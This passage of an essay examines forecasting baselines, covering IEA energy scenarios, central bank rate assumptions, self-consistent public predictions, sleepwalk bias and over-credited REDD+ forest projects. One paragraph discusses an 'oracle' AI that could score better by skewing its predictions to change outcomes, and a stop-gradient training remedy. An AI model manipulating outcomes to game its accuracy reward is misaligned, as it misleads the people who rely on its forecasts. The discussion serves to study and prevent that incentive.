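The Stated Policies Scenario has changed a good deal between editions. Evans and Nam trace when the IEA expected demand for each fuel to peak.

| Edition | Coal | Oil | Gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | in structural decline | too soon to declare a peak | too soon to declare a peak |
| 2022 | within a few years | mid-2030s | by the end of the decade |
| 2024 | before 2030 | before 2030 | before 2030 |
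| 2025 | at or near its peak | around 2030 | 2035 |

Some of these revisions reflect changes in policy, which the scenario is supposed to track, rather than errors. The IEA said in 2022 that the energy crisis had "turbo-charged" the shift away from fossil fuels. In 2025 it attributed the later peak in gas mainly to changes in US policy and lower gas prices, and it cut its projection of US renewable capacity in 2035 by 30%. Together, the US policy reversal and that year's other changes raised projected warming only from 2.4°C to 2.5°C, an increase of about a quarter of the gap between the two scenarios.

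In 2020 the IEA wrongly projected that, under the policies of the time, world coal demand would go into structural decline. Demand grew instead, mainly because of China, and reached a record in 2024. Carbon Brief had already suggested, in its coverage of the 2018 edition, that coal use might have peaked, and it said in its coverage of the 2023 edition that carbon dioxide emissions could peak as soon as that year. Emissions from energy reached another record in 2024. Evans now reports, from the 2026 edition, that emissions might have peaked in 2025.

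The IEA's scenario has sometimes put the peak in fossil fuel use too early, which supports its American critics. It is less clear that the scenario has been too optimistic overall. UNEP noted that since the Paris Agreement, solar and wind power have grown faster than forecast and fossil fuel use has grown more slowly. Coal and solar can both exceed projections if the world uses more electricity than expected.

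Short-term revisions are of little use for judging the IEA's scenarios, which describe how the stock of cars and power stations might change over decades. The Institute for Energy Research objects that events forced the IEA to raise its estimates of oil demand four times during 2024, but those estimates describe the near future, when that stock is almost fixed.

A fair test would separate the IEA's policy judgements from everything else, as CBO does when it adjusts an old projection for new laws. The simplest way would be to list the unadopted plans in each edition and check five years later how many of them governments had carried out. If the agency counted the ten plans in the example above and eight went ahead, it would have judged governments well, even if a war had made its figure for oil demand badly wrong.

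Annual additions of solar panels and the share of electric cars in new sales differ between the two scenarios within a few years, so they should be the earliest indicators of which scenario the world is closer to. Temperatures do not diverge until after 2035, and electricity demand grows by around 40% by then in both scenarios.

### The Hormuz crisis and the additional response case

In 2026 the Iran war severely disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas. The Gulf had lost 2.8 billion barrels of oil supply by November, according to *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Neither main scenario in the 2025 *Outlook* was built around such a war, so oil demand in 2026 is a poor test of either.

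The IEA does make forecasts over shorter periods. In August it forecast that world oil demand would fall by 1.6 million barrels a day in 2026, 510,000 more than it had forecast a month earlier, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA revises down 2026 oil demand forecast*. The agency blamed the closure of the strait and high fuel prices. Demand lost in this way can return when oil becomes cheap again, unless governments and households have made lasting changes in the meantime, such as replacing petrol cars.

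The IEA published its 2026 *Outlook* on 19 November. Evans reports that the main scenarios changed little, even though the IEA called the Hormuz crisis the largest energy shock in history. Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026) reports that projected warming under current or stated policies still ranges from 2.5°C to 2.9°C, while Evans puts the minimum at 2.4°C.

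The change may be small partly because of the scenarios' rules. Neither main scenario can include new laws until a government at least proposes them, and a government alarmed by the crisis may take years to pass them. The larger and more recent a shock is, the more of the eventual response these rules leave out.

The IEA dealt with this by adding the Additional Response Case, in which governments worried about energy security speed up electrification, improve efficiency and switch fuels to reduce their dependence on imports. The IEA's chapter *Potential additional responses* (2026) covers this case. According to the Reuters report, oil demand falls to 97 million barrels a day in 2035, against just over 101 million under stated policies, and to 85 million in 2050. Gas demand is more than 300 billion cubic metres lower than under stated policies.

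Electric vehicles in the case displace more than 11 million barrels of oil a day. That is more than twice the difference in total oil demand between the case and the Stated Policies Scenario, so the figure presumably includes many electric cars that people would have bought without any additional response.

Headwaters Wire reports that if serious risks to shipping persist, the amount of oil the world needs to ship through the Strait of Hormuz falls from 20 million barrels a day before the crisis to 8.5 million in 2030 and under 2 million by 2035. World demand in 2035 is only 4.4 million barrels a day lower than under stated policies. Most of the reduction in Hormuz traffic must therefore come from oil taking other routes or coming from other places, which consumption figures alone would not show. The Middle East remains the largest exporter.

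The reported figures come without probabilities. Reuters describes what could happen "if governments accelerate" their measures, and the IEA's executive director, Fatih Birol, said that the *Outlook* provides multiple scenarios, "none of which are forecasts". Birol still has strong views about the direction of change, and told Reuters that the energy world "will never be the same again". The Additional Response Case goes beyond announced policy to show what a stronger response would do, but it doesn't estimate how likely that response is.

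Readers who want an expected figure have to assign probabilities to the scenarios themselves. Someone who gave the additional response a 40% chance, and otherwise expected stated policies, would expect oil demand of about 99.6 million barrels a day in 2035. With an 80% chance, the figure would be about 97.9 million. Both estimates would also need to allow for governments doing less than they have said.

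Some evidence supports giving the response substantial weight. Samantha Gross, an energy specialist at the Brookings Institution, thought the disruption was "scary enough" to change both policy and consumer behaviour, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Oil Demand Falls for the First Time Since COVID*. S&P Global reports that Asian countries began changing their policies in March and that others followed. In the first quarter of 2026, sales of electric cars were 65% higher than a year earlier in India and 150% higher in South Korea. India is one of the two countries where the 2025 Current Policies Scenario projected that the electric share of car sales would never rise. Sales in a single quarter during a fuel crisis are not enough to establish what people will buy in 2035, and some of these buyers may go back to petrol if it becomes cheap.

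Beer (2026) notes in *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels* that four of the five energy futures in the *Outlook* show only incremental reductions in fossil fuel demand.

Responses will move from one scenario to another as governments act. A fuel-efficiency law that nobody has yet proposed can appear only in the Additional Response Case. The IEA can count it under stated policies once a government proposes it, and under current policies too once the government enacts it. Enactment would lower projected oil demand under current policies, but someone who had expected the law all along would have no reason to change their forecast.

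## Expected-response baselines: forecasting the reaction as well

An expected-response baseline includes the author's forecast of what people will do about a danger, even where no government has enacted or announced anything. The IEA's Stated Policies Scenario and CBO's practice of half-counting proposed rules include a response only once it has been proposed, and the IEA's Additional Response Case is not a forecast.

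A forecast based only on announced policy can leave out a response that most people expect, as the Bank of England's did in August 2022. Energy prices had soared after Russia invaded Ukraine, and most people expected the Government to do something about household bills. Following its convention of using the Government's latest official statement, the Bank assumed that no such help would come, and it forecast high inflation and a long recession. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, lists this among the forecasts that almost certainly differed from what the Bank's policymakers would have thought most reasonable. That November, the Chancellor said that some support with bills would continue after February, but not what form it would take. The policymakers made a "working assumption" about the support, which Bernanke calls a highly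 unusual exception.

### Holding the interest rate constant, or forecasting it

Central banks must choose a baseline when they project inflation, because their own decisions are a large part of the response to it. When a central bank raises its interest rate, borrowing costs more, households and firms spend less, and prices rise more slowly. Estimates of how long the effect on inflation takes to peak range from about nine months to four years, according to the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November. A bank therefore has to project inflation years ahead, and to do so it must assume what rate it will set in the meantime.

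Bernanke compared the Bank of England with six other central banks. Some use the path of interest rates implied by financial market prices, and others forecast their own decisions. An older convention keeps the rate at its present level. Alan Taylor, a member of the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets the Bank of England's interest rate, recalls in *Central reservations* (2026) that the Bank once did this.

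| Assumed interest rate | Who uses or used it |
|---|---|
| Constant at its present level | Bank of England in the past, and as a second projection at the time of Bernanke's review |
| The path that market prices imply | Bank of England, European Central Bank |
| The bank's own forecast, published | Norges Bank (Norway), the Riksbank (Sweden), Reserve Bank of New Zealand |
| A staff forecast, unpublished | Bank of Canada, US Federal Reserve |

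A projection that holds the interest rate constant can show inflation that the central bank would never allow. Suppose inflation is 5%, the target is 2% and the interest rate is 4%. If demand is strong, the projection might show inflation still at 4% three years later, but the bank would raise rates long before then. Like the CDC's Ebola projection, this is a no-action baseline that holds the response at its present level. It is useful to the bank because it shows that the present rate is too low.

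A market path for interest rates includes traders' guess about how the central bank will respond, but the bank may then use the same path under different conditions. In the Bank of England's November 2026 report, inflation at the end of 2027 is 4.0% in the central projection and 5.5% in an "adverse inflation" scenario, where oil and gas are more expensive. The Bank's interest rate rises from 4% to 4.9% along the same path in both. The Bank acknowledges that the right policy would probably differ from this path, and it separately shows the rates given by two policy formulas. On average, the rate is higher in the adverse scenario than in the central projection by 0.3 percentage points under one formula and 0.7 points under the other. As Bernanke points out, a risk scenario that leaves out the bank's response overstates the harm the risk would cause.

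Readers can infer from such a projection what the bank thinks it should do. In July 2026 the Bank's central projection had inflation falling below 2% if interest rates followed the market path, which rose to about 4.25%. An analyst quoted in LiveSquawk's *BoE holds rates as hawks gain another member* concluded that the Bank thought rates should rise by less than that, or stay at 3.75%. In November the Bank raised its rate to 4%, after energy prices rose well above the path it had assumed in July. The analyst may have read the July projection correctly, but it was conditional on energy prices as well as interest rates.

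Norges Bank, the Riksbank and the Reserve Bank of New Zealand avoid this puzzle by publishing the interest rates they expect to set and basing their economic forecasts on them. Their staff told Bernanke that market participants treat the published rates as forecasts rather than promises, and sometimes disagree with them. The Bank of Canada's staff derive an interest-rate path from how Canadian policymakers have behaved. The Federal Reserve's "dot plot" differs slightly because it shows the rate each official considers appropriate, which may not be the rate the committee will choose.

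When a projection includes the expected response, the danger appears in different figures. A central bank that forecasts its own interest rate decisions will usually project inflation returning to near its target, since those decisions are meant to bring it there. Someone who looks only at inflation may think nothing is wrong, because the problem appears in the projected interest rates and the unemployment that higher rates cause. Similarly, an epidemic forecast that includes a long lockdown might show few deaths, and a reader would need to see the length of the lockdown to know how dangerous the virus was.

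### What the Bank of England changed

Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, found that the Bank's recent forecasting errors had been large but similar to those of other central banks. He criticized the Bank for relying heavily on a central forecast that did not necessarily express its policymakers' views. He recommended giving that forecast less prominence, publishing alternative scenarios, and being "exceptionally clear" when the committee disagreed with the assumptions. He considered asking the committee to publish its own expected interest rates, but left that to future deliberations. Publishing them would make policy more transparent, but it might commit the committee to a path when it would prefer to give no guidance.

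There is some evidence that the choice makes little difference to accuracy. Bernanke cites Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld, who found that the Bank's constant-rate and market-path forecasts were about equally accurate up to 2010. He replies that the data are dated, that the Bank has never used its own path, and that accuracy is not the only issue. Policymakers base their decisions on their own outlook, so a forecast built on someone else's assumptions does not explain those decisions.

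The Bank of England (2024) committed to act on all 12 of Bernanke's recommendations. *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) describes the new arrangements. The central projection is now one that a majority of the committee considers a reasonable baseline, scenarios accompany it where appropriate, and each member can explain their views in the minutes. Bernanke wanted to abolish the Bank's fan charts, which show the range of likely outcomes. The Bank has kept them for now, but members no longer adjust the charts' shape to express a judgement about risks.

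In April 2026, with war in the Middle East disrupting energy supplies, the Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast. The central projection had returned by July, and in November it was still based on the market path for interest rates. So the Bank has made its assumptions clearer, but it has not adopted an expected-response baseline for its own interest rate. Its formulas for setting rates are a partial step towards one, since its 2021 and 2022 scenarios had not shown how rates would respond.

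Taylor would like the Bank to consider the Riksbank's approach. He argues that the market path has predicted interest rates very poorly over the past 20 years. It also includes a premium for bearing risk, so in recent years it has been higher than the rates investors expected. Interest rates that high would have pushed projected inflation below the 2% target, so forecasts that still ended near the target implied extra demand, which never arrived. Taylor thinks this partly explains why the Bank's errors went in one direction from February 2025 to February 2026. If he is right, a poor assumption about the response can distort the rest of a forecast when forecasters adjust other parts to get a plausible result.

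*Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025), a paper on the review, suggests that banks that cannot disclose their own expected path could compromise by letting the forecasting model generate the path.

### A forecast that has to stay true after publication

The market path can also go out of date immediately. If the Bank's announcement surprises traders, market interest rates move away from the path assumed in the new forecast. Taylor calls working out what the Bank really expects a "convoluted fixed-point problem". Any expected-response forecast has a similar difficulty if the people whose response it predicts will read it.

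Two papers in 1954 showed that a public forecast of a social event can be correct even when people react to it. Some scholars had concluded that this might be impossible, because a forecaster who allows for the public's reaction publishes a different number, the public reacts to that number instead, and so on without end. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied the price of a commodity when suppliers' expectations depend on a published forecast. Herbert Simon studied election polls that affect how people vote.

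Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sets out the argument. Let $P$ be the published forecast and $p$ the outcome. Because people react to the forecast, the outcome depends on it:

$$p = R(P)$$

A forecast $P^*$ stays correct after publication if $R(P^*) = P^*$. Such a forecast is a fixed point of $R$. The papers prove that one exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and $R$ is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

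The proof uses a theorem from topology, but the case of a single probability is simple. The true risk cannot be below an announced 0% or above an announced 100%. So as the announced number rises from 0% to 100%, the true risk starts at or above it and ends at or below it. Unless the true risk jumps, the two must be equal somewhere.

Suppose a danger has a 40% chance of causing harm if the announced risk is zero, and that people take more precautions the higher the announced risk. The true risk is 0.4 minus half the announced probability:

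$$p = 0.4 - 0.5P$$

If the forecaster announces a 40% risk, people take precautions that reduce it to 20%, so the forecast is too high. Announcing 20% leads people to take fewer precautions, which leaves the risk at 30%, above the forecast. The only forecast that stays accurate after people react to it is 26.7%. This comes from setting the announced risk $p$ equal to the actual risk $P$, which gives $1.5P = 0.4$.

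A forecaster could also approach this answer by trial and error, announcing 40%, then 20%, 30%, 25%, 27.5% and so on. But the theorem does not require the forecaster to catch up with the public gradually. The philosopher Roger Buck had thought it did, and Grunberg and Modigliani corrected him in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965). If people reacted more strongly, so that $p = 0.9 - 1.5P$, the self-consistent forecast would be 36%. Trial and error starting from 40% would then give 30%, 45%, 22.5% and 56%, moving further from the answer each time, so the forecaster has to solve the equation before publishing anything.

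That requires knowing how people will react, including how much they will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera notes that forecasters may never learn how people will react, even if a correct forecast exists. In the first example, suppose people react only half as strongly as the forecaster thinks. The forecaster announces 26.7%, but the true risk is 33.3%. The correct forecast would have been 32%.

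Later theorists disagreed about how reassuring the 1954 results were. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases where public forecasts defeat themselves. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modelled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction might not exist unless the forecaster used only a very narrow class of data. This was true even if the economy was otherwise well behaved.

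### When no single number works

Now suppose that society acts only if the announced risk is at least 20%. The risk is 5% with action and 40% without it.

Announcing a 30% risk triggers action, which lowers the true risk to 5%, but announcing 10% does not, so the true risk is 40%. If the forecaster announces 5%, society does not act and the risk is 40%. If the forecaster announces 40%, society acts and the risk is 5%. Every possible announcement is wrong, because the true risk drops from 40% to 5% when the announced number reaches the threshold for action, and the two numbers are never equal.

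The conditional forecast "5% if society acts and 40% if it does not" stays true whatever the forecaster announces, as long as the announcement affects the danger only by changing how society responds. The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional predictions for this reason. The forecast leaves open whether society will act, which some readers will want to know.

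A commenter on the essay argues that such cases are unusual, and contrasts a friend who deliberately runs a half marathon in a different time from the one you predicted with quantities such as degrees of warming. This is probably right for large populations, where people and governments become alarmed at different points. A single legislature that either passes a law or does not is closer to the threshold example. Even then, if a forecaster is unsure where the threshold lies, their estimate of the chance of action may rise gradually with the announced risk.

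Forecasting can still be very hard when the reaction is gradual. Suppose the chance that society acts rises steadily from zero at an announced risk of 15% to certainty at 25%. The self-consistent forecast is then 20.6%. But if the forecaster announces 22%, the true risk is 15.5%, and if the announcement is 19%, the true risk is 26%. A correct forecast exists because the reaction is continuous, but when people react sharply, a small error in the announcement moves the true risk much further in the opposite direction.

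### Performative prediction

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues developed a general formulation of the problem for machine learning, which they called performative prediction. It occurs when using a model changes the data the model is meant to predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high chance of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely.

Perdomo and colleagues distinguished performatively stable models from performatively optimal ones. A stable model is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data would not improve it. An optimal model has the lowest error of any model when each is tested on the data that its own use produces. They showed that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the data do not change too much in response to the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions.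 Similarly, trial and error in the examples above worked with the weaker reaction and failed with the stronger one.

The distinction matters because a forecaster whose reward depends on accuracy can gain by exaggerating. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the announced probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the harm happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The expected score is

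$$p(1-P)^2 + (1-p)P^2$$

With $p = 0.4 - 0.5P$, the expected score is lowest, at 0.189, when the forecaster announces a risk of 32.5% and the true risk is only 23.75%. The self-consistent forecast of 26.7% has an expected score of 0.196. Overstating the risk by almost nine percentage points gives a better score because the higher announcement makes the harm less likely and so easier to predict. In the threshold example, the best score comes from announcing exactly 20%, just enough to trigger action, although the true risk is then 5%.

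*Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, examines this incentive in an "oracle" AI, a system that makes predictions and can influence the world through them. The remedy in the title, a stop-gradient, is an instruction in training that makes the system adjust its prediction as though the prediction had no effect on the outcome. In the first example, this removes the reward for changing the risk and leads to the self-consistent prediction of 26.7%.

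### Political guesses inside a technical number

The most serious objection to an expected-response baseline is that it mixes a technical estimate with a political one. Suppose two forecasters each put the chance of a disaster at 12%, and both think a response would prevent it entirely. The first thinks the chance of disaster without a response is 40% and the chance of no response is 30%. The second puts these at 15% and 80%. They publish the same number even though they disagree about how dangerous the hazard is and how governments will behave.

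Official forecasters have reasons to avoid such guesses. People Bernanke interviewed said that if the Bank of England's forecasts included tax and spending policies the Government had not announced, the Bank could seem to be "front-running" decisions that belong to the Government. The Federal Reserve's staff feel free to forecast such policies because they don't publish their assumptions. Keeping the assumptions private protects the Fed's policymakers from political trouble, but it prevents outsiders from checking them.

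Publishing the forecast of the response separately answers much of the objection. Anyone who thinks the Riksbank will set higher rates than it expects can see the assumption and adjust for it. But central banks have an unusually easy task, because they forecast their own decisions, usually with an explicit inflation target to guide them. An epidemic modeller who forecasts what a parliament will do has neither advantage. So the success of published interest-rate paths is only weak evidence that other forecasters could predict responses well.

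### Whether counting the response discourages it

The essay on catastrophic risks describes a second worry. Climate scientists may fear that publishing predictions that allow for society's response will calm the concern driving that response. The first example above shows that this fear can be reasonable. Announcing the accurate, self-consistent forecast of 26.7% leaves the risk at 26.7%, while announcing an exaggerated 40% reduces it to 20%.

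The advantage of exaggerating may not last. If forecasters repeatedly announce a 40% risk and harm follows only 20% of the time, people may start to discount their warnings. A later announcement of 40% then prompts a weaker reaction and prevents less harm. Someone who wants to cause alarm without saying anything false can instead publish the risk assuming no response and label it as such.

Forecasting a response may discourage some people from acting and encourage others. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who contribute to a common good when they think it is in danger, from "trackers", who contribute when they expect others to. Suppose a health agency forecasts that an outbreak will stay small because most people will get vaccinated. Hermits may decide not to bother, while trackers may book an appointment because they expect others to get vaccinated. The forecast reduces vaccination if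 hermits predominate and increases it if trackers do, so the agency would need evidence about its audience to predict the effect.

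## When a baseline overstates danger and when it understates it

A common criticism of no-action projections is that they make dangers look worse than they are, because people will in fact respond. This inflation argument has four premises:

- People respond to a danger they can see coming.
- Their response reduces the harm.
- The projection's baseline leaves that response out.
- The audience reads the projection as a forecast.

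A projection overstates the danger only if people respond, the response helps, the baseline leaves that response out, and readers take the figure as a forecast because they don't know it assumes no response. If nobody responds, or the response does not help, the no-action figure is the right forecast. If the baseline already counts the response, a reader who discounts the figure again will underestimate the danger. A reader could easily make this mistake with UNEP's projection of 2.6°C of warming, which already assumes that governments keep their pledges. The headlines about Ebola and COVID-19 show that some journalists leave out the assumption of no response, but not how many readers go on to expect the projected deaths.

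Even if all four premises hold, the overstatement may be small. Suppose a danger causes harm 30% of the time without a response, and there is an 80% chance that people respond. If a response always prevents the harm, the forecast is 6%, and the no-action figure is five times too high. If a quarter of responses come too late to help and the rest halve the risk, the forecast is 21%, and the no-action figure is 1.4 times too high. The chance of a response is the same in both cases, so knowing that chance isn't enough to decide how much to discount a warning.

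### Sleepwalk bias

Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, argues that people often underestimate how far others will go to avoid a bad outcome. The examples are Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a revolution, predictions of environmental disaster and resource shortages, and the "Y2K" fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000. Schubert thinks most or all of these could have ended in catastrophe if people had not worked hard to prevent it.

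Schubert suggests two causes. One is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will interrupt it. The other is that people confuse predictions, which state what the speaker would bet on, with warnings about what will happen unless people act. Some failed predictions look better if they were meant as warnings.

Speakers may also benefit when audiences take a warning as a forecast. People expect somebody to act, so "disaster will follow if no action is taken" may not alarm them. A high probability of disaster, all things considered, is more frightening, and Schubert suggests that this might be why people predict disasters instead of warning about them. If so, some audiences take warnings as forecasts because the speakers intend them to.

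Schubert argues that sleepwalk bias would be a reason to worry somewhat less about existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future, but that people who study these risks may have overcome the bias or even overcorrected for it. Schubert also warns against reducing efforts to prevent existential risks, since optimistic predictions can be self-defeating too.

One commenter replied with examples of "anti-sleepwalk bias". In 1914, diplomats had more than a month to prevent a world war and failed. The *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, yet the crew did not fill the lifeboats. Before the 2008 financial crisis, traders could be reckless because they thought the monetary authorities had solved the problem of recessions. Schubert asked whether these examples showed people wrongly predicting that others would act, or only showed that nobody acted. The distinction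 matters because a disaster that everyone expected and nobody prevented involves no error of prediction, though the commenter's account of 2008 does describe such an error.

Another commenter cited the cartoonist Scott Adams, who claimed that humanity always avoids slow-moving disasters it can see coming. Schubert makes the weaker claim that sleepwalking into disaster does happen, but less often than people expect. Other commenters criticised Adams's examples. Malthus had said only that food would run out if the population grew without limit. The Cold War ended when the Soviet Union unexpectedly fell apart, so it is a poor example of people foreseeing a nuclear war and averting it. Participants also listed disasters that people had seen coming and failed to stop, including the Second World War and the collapse of major fisheries.

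The most serious objection is that both sides chose their own examples. One commenter said that testing for the bias would require a representative sample of predictions and warnings, and admitted that this would be hard to collect. The sample would also need to record what each forecaster expected people to do and what people actually did. Without such evidence, sleepwalk bias is a plausible hypothesis, but we don't know how large any such bias is.

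In response to the comments, Schubert listed conditions that make real sleepwalking more likely:

- The disaster comes too fast for people to react.
- It is hard to tell whether it is coming, as with the financial crisis and possibly advanced AI.
- People can see it, but more immediate concerns matter more to them.
- Conflict gets in the way, or each party hopes that others will bear the cost.
- The technical problem is harder than people first thought.

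Schubert guesses that people don't distinguish enough between dangers that meet these conditions and those that don't. If so, they sometimes underestimate sleepwalking, though Schubert thinks they overestimate it more often. The conditions seem more useful than the claim about an average bias, because a forecaster can check whether a particular danger meets them. In spring 2020, for example, many Americans could reduce their own risk of infection by staying at home, and they did so without waiting for orders. People can do little to reduce their own exposure to climate change by cutting their emissions, so there is less reason to expect a similar response.

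### When policy is likely to weaken

A baseline that holds policy fixed can understate danger because it leaves out the possibility that governments will weaken their safeguards. The argument that such baselines inflate danger depends on the missing response being protective. Suppose the chance of harm is 35% if a government cuts its safeguards, 20% if it keeps them and 8% if it strengthens them. The fixed-policy baseline is then 20%, which is too low if the government cuts its safeguards and too high if it strengthens them.

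| Safeguards | Chance of the policy | Chance of harm given it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut | 50% | 35% | 17.5% |
| Kept | 30% | 20% | 6.0% |
| Strengthened | 20% | 8% | 1.6% |
| All together | 100% | | 25.1% |

The frozen-policy baseline gives 20%, about a fifth below the forecast of 25.1%. If the chances of cutting and strengthening were swapped, the forecast would be 17%, and the same baseline would overstate the danger.

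Policy does not have to be likelier to weaken for this to happen. Cutting the safeguards adds 15 percentage points to the risk, while strengthening them removes only 12. If $w$ is the chance that the government weakens policy and $s$ the chance that it strengthens policy, then

$$\text{forecast} - \text{frozen baseline} = 15w - 12s$$

in percentage points. The frozen baseline is therefore too low whenever $w$ is more than four-fifths of $s$. With a 30% chance of each, the forecast is 20.9%. This asymmetry is likely wherever safeguards have diminishing returns, because those already in place then do more good than the next ones would.

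If cutting the safeguards means removing all of them, the no-action estimate for the same danger is 35%, about 10 points too high, while the frozen-policy estimate is 5 points too low. Someone who says "the baseline" exaggerates the risk therefore needs to specify which baseline they mean.

Governments sometimes weaken policy. The reversal of US climate policy in 2025 contributed to a small rise in the IEA's projected warming, and Congress responded to the surplus that CBO projected in 2001 by cutting taxes and raising spending.

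A baseline that leaves out a response does not overstate the danger if that response would have failed. Leaving out a late response overstates the danger less than leaving out a prompt one, because delay makes a response less effective, as in the CDC's Ebola projections. If a response would backfire, even a no-action baseline can understate the danger. The forecast as a whole would understate it only if the responses people might make did more harm than good on average, and showing that would take separate evidence.

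### Forest credits and predicted deforestation

Once people act on a danger, nobody can observe what would have happened if they hadn't. Researchers can estimate this better in forest conservation than in most fields, because they can compare protected forests with similar unprotected ones.

Developers of conservation projects under a scheme called REDD+ (reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation) sell carbon credits, mostly to companies that want to offset their own emissions. Each credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the atmosphere. Before a project starts, its developer predicts how much forest would disappear without it, usually from past deforestation. If $B$ is this baseline, $O$ is the deforestation later observed in the project area and $c$ is the carbon in each hectare, then

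$$\text{credits} = c\,(B - O)$$

In this market, a no-action baseline is treated as a forecast by design. Andreas Kontoleon of the University of Cambridge said in a statement quoted by Malay Mail (2023) that developers are "predicting whether someone will chop down a tree and selling that prediction".

Credits depend on the difference between predicted and actual losses, so they magnify errors in the baseline. Suppose a developer predicts the loss of 1,000 hectares, and only 400 disappear. The project earns credits for saving 600. If 500 hectares would have disappeared without the project, it saved 100. A baseline twice as high as it should have been therefore gave the project six times as many credits as it should have received.

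*Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) tested such baselines in Peru, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Tanzania, Zambia and Cambodia. For each project, the study looked for unprotected areas elsewhere in the country with similar characteristics and similar pressure on the forest. It then weighted and combined a few of them so that their deforestation matched the project area's before the project began. This synthetic control showed what would probably have happened afterwards without the project. Changes in prices and national policy affected the control areas too, so the resulting baseline leaves out only the project and includes everyone else's responses.

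*Science* published the final version of the study in August 2023. Of the 26 project sites it covered, eight showed some evidence of reduced deforestation. The projects' own baselines implied up to 89 million carbon credits by 2020, but only 5.4 million (6%) corresponded to additional carbon savings, according to the University of Cambridge's *Millions of carbon credits are generated by overestimating forest preservation*. Mongabay's *REDD projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023) reports that 68% of the credits came from projects that had not significantly reduced deforestation.

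Some of the excess in this market comes from omitted responses. In an earlier study of Brazil, West and others found that project baselines relied on high deforestation rates from before 2004. Government policies then greatly reduced deforestation, and the projects could claim credit for the reduction. But West and colleagues saw no comparable national decline in the six countries of the 2023 study, and they blamed the methods used to construct the baselines. Their result is therefore weak evidence for sleepwalk bias, because most of the projects seem to have overestimated how much deforestation would occur without them.

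### The certifiers' objections

Most of the criticism came from Verra, the organisation that certified the projects, and from researchers who work with REDD+ developers or data. Verra's *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023) objects that the study covered only 24 of 93 registered projects and that some control areas were hundreds of kilometres away in different kinds of forest. It also argues that researchers building synthetic controls make many choices and can pick the ones that give the result they want.

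Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), one of whom sat on a Verra advisory group, made similar criticisms in more detail in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*. They argued that the satellite data miss so much deforestation that the study could have understated the projects' benefits by 17% to 89%. One Congolese project existed to stop logging in a concession, but none of its four control areas was in a logging concession, and three were mostly savanna. When the critics removed one step from the procedure for choosing control areas, the results for seven projects reversed. One Colombian project went from showing 7,000 hectares less deforestation than its control to showing 2,500 hectares more.

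These are good reasons to distrust the result for any single project, but much weaker reasons to trust the baselines. Mitchard and colleagues also found two calculation errors, but correcting both raises the share of real credits only from 6.1% to 9.8%. *The REDD controversy* (2024), by the carbon-credit rating firm Calyx Global, calls the difference "immaterial". The firm gives the example of a Tanzanian project that Mitchard and colleagues had used to criticise the synthetic controls. The project's area had been losing about 7 hectares a year, or 35 if the satellites missed four-fifths of the loss, while its baseline loss for 2020 was 547 hectares.

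*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six evaluations covering 44 projects. The projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported, with a 95% range of 5.4 to 26.5. A few very large projects account for much of this excess, and the average ratio per project was 4.1. Three projects had saved more forest than they claimed.

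Swinfield and colleagues also tested the objection that poor detection explains the gap. This is unlikely, because a widely used global satellite dataset showed more deforestation in the project areas than the developers' own maps did. They could not make the same comparison for the reference areas, the forests that developers had used to set their baselines.

Those reference areas also undermine Verra's argument that local comparisons are better. One Peruvian project used the land immediately outside its boundary as its reference area. That land was on average 13.8 hours' travel from healthcare and was 78% forested, compared with 25.5 hours and 95% for the project. People could reach it more easily to clear it. The control areas chosen by matching were scattered across Peru but were nearly identical to the project on the measured characteristics.

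Most of the six evaluations came from the synthesis's co-authors, who include West. The exception, by Tang and colleagues, also found over-crediting. It covered 66 project units in 12 countries and could verify only 13.2% of credits, according to Eos' *REDD+ Results and Realities*. In *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) conclude that any unmeasured differences between forests chosen for protection and other forests cannot account for the excess credits. The evidence for large overstatement is strong, though the exact ratio is uncertain.

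### How well the projects worked

The same evaluations test whether a response reduces harm. Of the 44 projects, 36 had less deforestation than their controls, although for many the difference was not statistically significant. The other eight had more deforestation, but the difference was significant for only one. Protection usually reduced deforestation, but typically by about a quarter as much as the developer claimed.

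Some projects may have started too late to do much good. West and colleagues note that many claimed a start date well before they were certified, which let them earn credits for the years in between. These projects may have had little money to protect the forest until they could sell the credits. Projects can also push clearing into neighbouring forests, which reduces the total benefit and can make comparisons with those forests misleading.

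Forests can burn even after a project has sold credits for protecting them. Fires in 2026 burned more than a quarter of Indonesia's Rimba Raya, the world's fifth-largest offset project, according to *The Rimba Raya REDD project has been severely burned* (Lang, 2026). The Indonesian government had revoked the project's licence in 2024, so it is unclear how much protection the forest still had.

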